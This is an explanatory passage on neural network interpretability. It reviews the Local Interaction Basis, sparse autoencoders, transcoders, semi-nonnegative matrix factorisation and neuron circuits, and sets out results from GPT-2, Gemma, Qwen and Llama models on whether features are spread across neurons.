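In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested on real networks whether a change of basis could give each feature its own axis. They assumed that features have directions that don't line up with the neurons, and that there are no more features than dimensions. They chose this assumption because it gives a simpler description than superposition does.

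Their method works backward from the last layer and changes the coordinates of each layer in two stages:

1. Find the directions along which the activations vary most, a standard technique called principal component analysis (PCA). Drop directions with almost no variation and rescale the rest to vary equally.
2. Measure how strongly a small change in each direction affects each feature in the next layer. Rotate the axes to line up with the strongest effects, drop directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by their importance.

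Because the method rescales between the two rotations, the new axes need not be at right angles in the original space. The method can therefore find some skewed arrangements that a pure rotation would miss.

The method worked fairly well on a small image classifier. In each layer, one direction accounted for almost all of the separation between animals and vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. In the final layer, that direction ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly about 93% of the time, compared with about 95% for the whole network. Setting the value along that direction to the average for the correct group raised the network's accuracy across all ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%.

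On five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the method was better than PCA at leaving out directions that had no effect on the answer. But its directions were not clearly more likely to represent a single frequency of the sines and cosines. On this second measure, it did better than PCA on one model, slightly worse on another and tied on three.

On language models, it did not make the features easier to understand. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found similar ones. Most of the others that Bushnaq and colleagues examined had no clear meaning. One was highest mainly on "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its intermediate values.

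The connections between layers weren't much simpler either. The researchers removed as many connections as they could while keeping the increase in the model's loss below 0.1. They could remove 80–95% with either PCA or their own method, and slightly more with their own, though the results were noisy. On TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, their method consistently did better than PCA in the attention and MLP layers, but they doubted that a similar gain would make GPT-2 small much easier to interpret.

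Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that the method failed because language models have more features than dimensions. That is plausible, especially since they found it easier to interpret features from sparse autoencoders, which allow more directions than dimensions. But the failure is only weak evidence, because the method could miss a good set of axes even if one exists. The researchers hadn't proved that their choice of axes gives the fewest connections. They also applied the method to GPT-2's residual stream before and after each MLP, not to the neurons inside. The stream is probably more crowded, since GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer but only 768 dimensions in its stream.

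Bushnaq and colleagues note that a layer's activation space could divide into subspaces, only some of which have more features than dimensions. A single change of coordinates could then separate the subspaces and give each feature in the uncrowded ones its own axis, but the crowded subspaces would still have more features than axes.

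## Finding spread features with more directions than neurons

A rotation gives a layer only as many axes as it has neurons, which is too few if the layer represents more features than that. An overcomplete dictionary removes this limit by using more directions than the layer has neurons. It describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of only a few of these directions.

With so many directions, the same activations can be described in many ways. In the earlier five-neuron example, "social security" gives activations of (2, 2, 2, 0, 0). Suppose the dictionary contains the five neuron axes plus one direction for "social security" and one for "prime factors". The table shows two exact descriptions of these activations.

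| Description of "social security" | Entries used | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on each of the axes for neurons 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.46 on the "social security" direction | 1 | 3.46 |

If we require few active entries, we choose the second description. For a phrase that activates only neuron 1, the shortest description uses that neuron's axis. The method therefore doesn't assume that features are spread over neurons, and it can also find features with a dedicated neuron.

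### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary from examples. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on the neuron activations of an MLP layer. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activations, x, at each token.
2. Compute a strength for each dictionary entry, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ). Each entry has its own weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ, and all entries share the constant vector c.
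3. Rebuild the activations from these strengths, x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and has length 1.
4. Compute the loss, |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.
5. Adjust the weights, biases, directions and constant vector to reduce the average loss.

The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the total strength of the active entries. Both descriptions in the table above rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty is 6λ for the first and 3.46λ for the second. The directions must have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller, without making the description any sparser.

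The encoder in step 2 also has to distinguish overlapping features. "Social security" and "prime factors" share neuron 3, so projecting onto the "social security" direction gives 3.46 for the first phrase and 1.15 for the second. If wᵢ is 1.5 times the direction, bᵢ is −1.73 and c is zero, the strengths become 3.46 and 0.

As a side effect, the penalty makes strengths slightly too low. With λ = 0.2, the loss for "social security" is lowest at a strength of 3.36 instead of 3.46, because this small reduction lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. Some newer dictionaries avoid this by keeping only the k highest strengths at each token.

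An exact search for the sparsest description would be far too slow in general. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a very powerful search might recover features the model can't access, so they chose an encoder only about as powerful as an MLP layer.

### Features in a layer of 512 neurons

Before they settled on dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. Even with only one active neuron per token, the neurons were often polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B,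 the model always splits its probability between two tokens and its loss is only ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

They then trained dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer has 512 neurons. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries. They mostly analyzed a dictionary with 4,096 entries, eight times the number of neurons. Of its entries, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active in fewer than one in a million.

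One entry responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this entry. When its strength is above 5, the share rises to 98%. The researchers looked for a matching neuron in three ways:

- They checked the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Only one neuron had any Arabic text among them, and only in one passage.
- They examined the entry's direction. Its three largest coefficients were negative, and 27 neurons had coefficients of at least 0.1 in size.
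- They found the neuron whose activations were most correlated with the entry's. It fired on a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part.

Entries for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) had no close match among the neurons either. The highest correlation with any neuron was 0.1 for Hebrew and 0.18 for base64. When the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random start, its dictionary contained entries whose activations correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 with those of these four.

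Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia that seemed dedicated to French. A layer of 512 neurons has much less room to give each language its own neuron. Different languages seldom occur at the same token, so they can share a neuron and will rarely interfere by activating it at the same time.

The autoencoder is trained only on the activations, so an entry's effect on the model's predictions is an independent check. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic entry from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a dictionary on a model whose weights they had shuffled. They could make little sense of its entries except those for single tokens, so the more complicated features must depend on what the original model had learned.

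One of the researchers rated how well he could explain the activations of typical dictionary entries and typical neurons, without knowing which kind he was rating. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which avoids judging a neuron like N111 only by its top passages. The median rating was 12 for dictionary entries and 0 for neurons, with ratings above 8 counting as quite interpretable.

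This is good evidence that a dictionary can find features that no single neuron shows. It is less clear how many features the layer has. The researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one may split a feature into several entries. Even this dictionary has more than one entry for Arabic, including one that fires on the prefix "al-" where the main entry doesn't. The dictionary also describes the layer incompletely. When the researchers replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

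### Transcoders predict a layer's output

A sparse autoencoder starts from activations that the neurons have already computed, so it doesn't show how the layer detected a phrase. A transcoder starts from the layer's input, h, and predicts its output, y:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ŷ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

loss = |y − ŷ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Each transcoder unit has input weights eᵢ and an output vector dᵢ, like a neuron. In principle, one unit can combine "social" and "security", then write to the residual stream what a group of neurons would have written together. Researchers can then trace the phrase through one unit instead of many neurons.

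But the transcoder may compute the right output differently from the layer it imitates. For example, it could learn a unit for "social security" because the phrase is common in its training text, even if the layer has no separate signal for that phrase. Researchers can partly test for this by changing the input slightly and comparing how the outputs of the layer and the transcoder change.

### Groups of neurons that fire together

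Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) describes each feature as a small group of neurons. It starts with a matrix A that has one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximates it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z contains one feature's neuron weights, which can be positive or negative. Y gives each feature a nonnegative strength at each token. The algorithm starts from random values and improves Z and Y in turn. It also sets all but the largest weights in each column of Z to zero. Researchers can use Y to find the tokens where a feature is strong, which helps them work out what the feature means.

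In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) looked for 100 to 400 features per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small, far fewer than the number of neurons in a layer. Their results can therefore show that a feature uses several neurons, but not that a layer has more features than neurons.

In their causal comparison, the researchers tested whether they could use a feature to change what the model writes. They amplified one feature at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". For each feature, they tried seven strengths in each direction, positive and negative, and generated eight continuations at each setting, for a total of 112. Another language model scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the feature's concept. The researchers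 kept the best setting for each feature.

SNMF did better than sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

The comparison may favour SNMF, though. A hundred features that have to describe a whole dataset are probably broader than a random sample from a much larger public dictionary. It may also be easier to make a model write about a broad concept. Shafran and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on the same data as SNMF, but found it hard to make them sparse without leaving many entries permanently inactive.

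They learned more about how features share neurons from an experiment on the days of the week. In GPT-2 Large, they amplified the neurons shared by all seven days and, separately, the neurons used by only one day. The table gives some of the resulting changes in the model's next-token scores.

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all days | +5.8 | +5.7 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
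| Only in the Tuesday feature | −3.3 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −2.8 |
| Only in the Thursday feature | −0.9 | −1.0 | +4.5 | −0.5 |

The shared neurons make every day more likely. The Tuesday neurons select Tuesday mainly by making the other days less likely. If the two effects add together, amplifying both groups would raise Tuesday's score by 6.2 and Monday's by 2.5.

Each day's feature is spread over several neurons, and the days share many of them. This doesn't require superposition, because the shared neurons seem to have a coherent meaning, "a day of the week", like the "living" neuron in the soccer example.

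### Circuits made of neurons

A dictionary is an extra model that researchers have to train, and it never reproduces the original activations exactly. Arora and colleagues asked whether tracing circuits requires a dictionary. A circuit is a set of units that is enough to reproduce some behaviour when all other units stay at their average activations.

Earlier work had found that circuits of neurons needed many more units than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues say this was because researchers had often tested the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations, and had ranked the units with a noisy method.

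The new comparison tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to choose the units and another 40 pairs to test them. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms.

To rank the units, they used a method called RelP. For each sentence, it treats the model's nonlinear steps as if they were linear, which makes it possible to estimate every neuron's contribution in a single backward pass through the model. With the older ranking method, circuits of neurons still needed somewhat more units than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP, the difference disappeared. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, out of 458,752 in the model. (The count treats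 the same neuron at two different tokens as two units.)

A single neuron can also have a large effect. The researchers gave the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 made the model answer most of them with the state instead of its capital.

A sparse circuit may still consist of polysemantic neurons. If the three "social security" neurons were enough to control the model's response to that phrase, they would form a very sparse circuit, even though they also fire on many unrelated phrases. Those other responses wouldn't affect a test that used only texts about social security. Similarly, testing an agreement neuron only on sentences about secretaries and cars can't show whether it also fires on chemical formulas.

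Agreement also matters in a large share of English sentences, so in this respect it is more like the language of a text than a compound word. A small circuit for agreement is therefore weak evidence about how the model detects thousands of rare phrases.

### Transcoder units that match neurons

If neurons and dictionaries both give sparse circuits, some of their units may be the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It calls a transcoder unit a neuron feature if its input weights and output vector both point in similar directions to those of a single neuron, with a cosine of at least 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test.

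In these models' gated MLP layers, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative. The paper counts the two signs as separate units, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B give 20,480 units. A random direction in this model's 2,560-dimensional residual stream would have a cosine of about 0.08 with the closest unit, so matches above 0.6 are very unlikely to be coincidences.

The table gives the share of neuron features about two-thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, with a minimum cosine of 0.6.

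| Model | Share of the transcoder's units | Share of its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the units but account for most of the activations, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as the other units.

The neuron features also account for most of the similarity between the transcoder and the layer it imitates. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers compared how the two outputs respond to small changes in the input and found a cosine of about 0.3. The cosine was about the same with only the neuron features, but about 0.05 with only the other units. In a separate test, they kept only the few dozen most active neurons at each token and trained a simple linear correction for the missing ones. This changed the model's predictions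 less than replacing the layers with transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately.

The evidence from repeated training is more mixed. A unit that reflects something real in the layer should reappear when researchers train the transcoder again from a different random start. In one design with about 256,000 units, 20,400 units reappeared, and 12,600 of them were neuron features. But in another design of similar size, about 67,000 units reappeared, and only 13,000 units in the whole transcoder were neuron features. At least four-fifths of the units that reappeared in this second design therefore match no single neuron, and the paper doesn't explain what they are.

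The number of neuron features also depends on the transcoder's initial weights. When the researchers set the initial input weights to those of neurons, 92% of the units ended up with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Both transcoders reached the same loss despite this difference, so a transcoder's units aren't a direct measurement of the layer's features.

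Units that don't closely match a neuron may still matter, as a test on arithmetic shows. Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers with the help of 28 neurons in layer 18, and one transcoder has 87 units that write to the same part of the stream. Removing the 63 units that closely match a neuron reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The paper concludes that those 24 are probably artefacts of training, but removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%. That drop is much larger than the separate effects would suggest, so the 24 units may back up the other 63.

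A match with a neuron doesn't show that the neuron has only one meaning, either. In Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as the neuron it matches. The researchers also asked a language model to decide which of two units had produced a given passage. The model did about as well for neurons as for transcoder units when the researchers used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when they used the whole range.

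### Phrase detection in early layers

On 113 general classification tasks, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best single transcoder unit in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron averaged 0.856 and the transcoder unit 0.845. The tasks where transcoders did better were consistently the compound words that Gurnee and colleagues had studied. The researchers therefore built their test of 1,500 word pairs to measure how well neurons and transcoder units detect phrases in each of the first six layers.

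The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the phrase gets a higher value than a randomly chosen near miss. In this model, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added its output, so even layer 0 can detect phrases.

| Layer | One neuron | Eight neurons | One transcoder unit | Eight transcoder units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
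| 1 | 0.886 | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.871 | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.874 | 0.984 | 0.964 | 0.988 |

A single neuron ranks the two texts wrongly 11–15% of the time, and eight neurons together 1–2% of the time. In every layer, eight neurons do slightly better than one transcoder unit. The same is true in all six layers of Qwen 3 4B. We would expect this if the layer spreads each phrase over several neurons and the transcoder collects the signal into one unit.

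These scores have the same weaknesses as the original probes' scores, because they come from near misses and the paper reports no control with random pairs. The transcoder also has an advantage because it has about 13 times as many units to choose from.

The difference on ordinary text is much larger. For each phrase, the researchers took the best single transcoder unit and the best single neuron from the six layers, then found the passage of web text that activated each most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, this passage contained the phrase for 75.6% of the selected transcoder units and 0.0% of the selected neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%. A different transcoder for Qwen had similar classification scores but reached only 2.6% on this measure, so a transcoder doesn't automatically learn a separate unit for each phrase. The researchers are unsure how far the original models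 represent the phrases as separate features.

A model with many more neurons per layer may need less sharing. Gemma 4 26B-A4B divides part of each MLP layer into 128 groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only eight of them for each token. The 128 experts contain about 90,000 neurons per layer. The best neuron's top passage contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases, far more often than in Gemma 3 4B. But the two models have quite different designs, so size may not be the only reason.

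In 11 of the 13 transcoders, neuron features become more common in later layers. The table shows their share of all activations in the two halves of some of the models, with a minimum cosine of 0.7.

| Model | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

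The pattern is clearer for the units that most influence the model's answer. Among the ten most influential units per token in Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 13% of those in the first third of the layers and 60% of those in the last third. But in the larger Qwen models, the share was highest in the middle layers.

These results are compatible with spread detection of compound words, which happens mostly in the first few layers. Spread detection could also occur in layers where neuron features account for many of the activations, because any one phrase is rare and contributes very little to that total. But a low share of neuron features doesn't prove superposition, because the units that don't match a neuron could represent spread features or be left over from the transcoder's random initialization. The paper notes that the share in early layers is especially sensitive to how researchers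 train the transcoder.

Late layers can also combine polysemantic neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 of 34 are active. One also fires on "transparent", another on other colours, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "ted". A transcoder for this layer has units whose strongest activations are all on "red". One unit's output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the first neuron's output vector and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors. The researchers chose this single prompt for close study, so we can't infer from it how common such combinations are in late layers.
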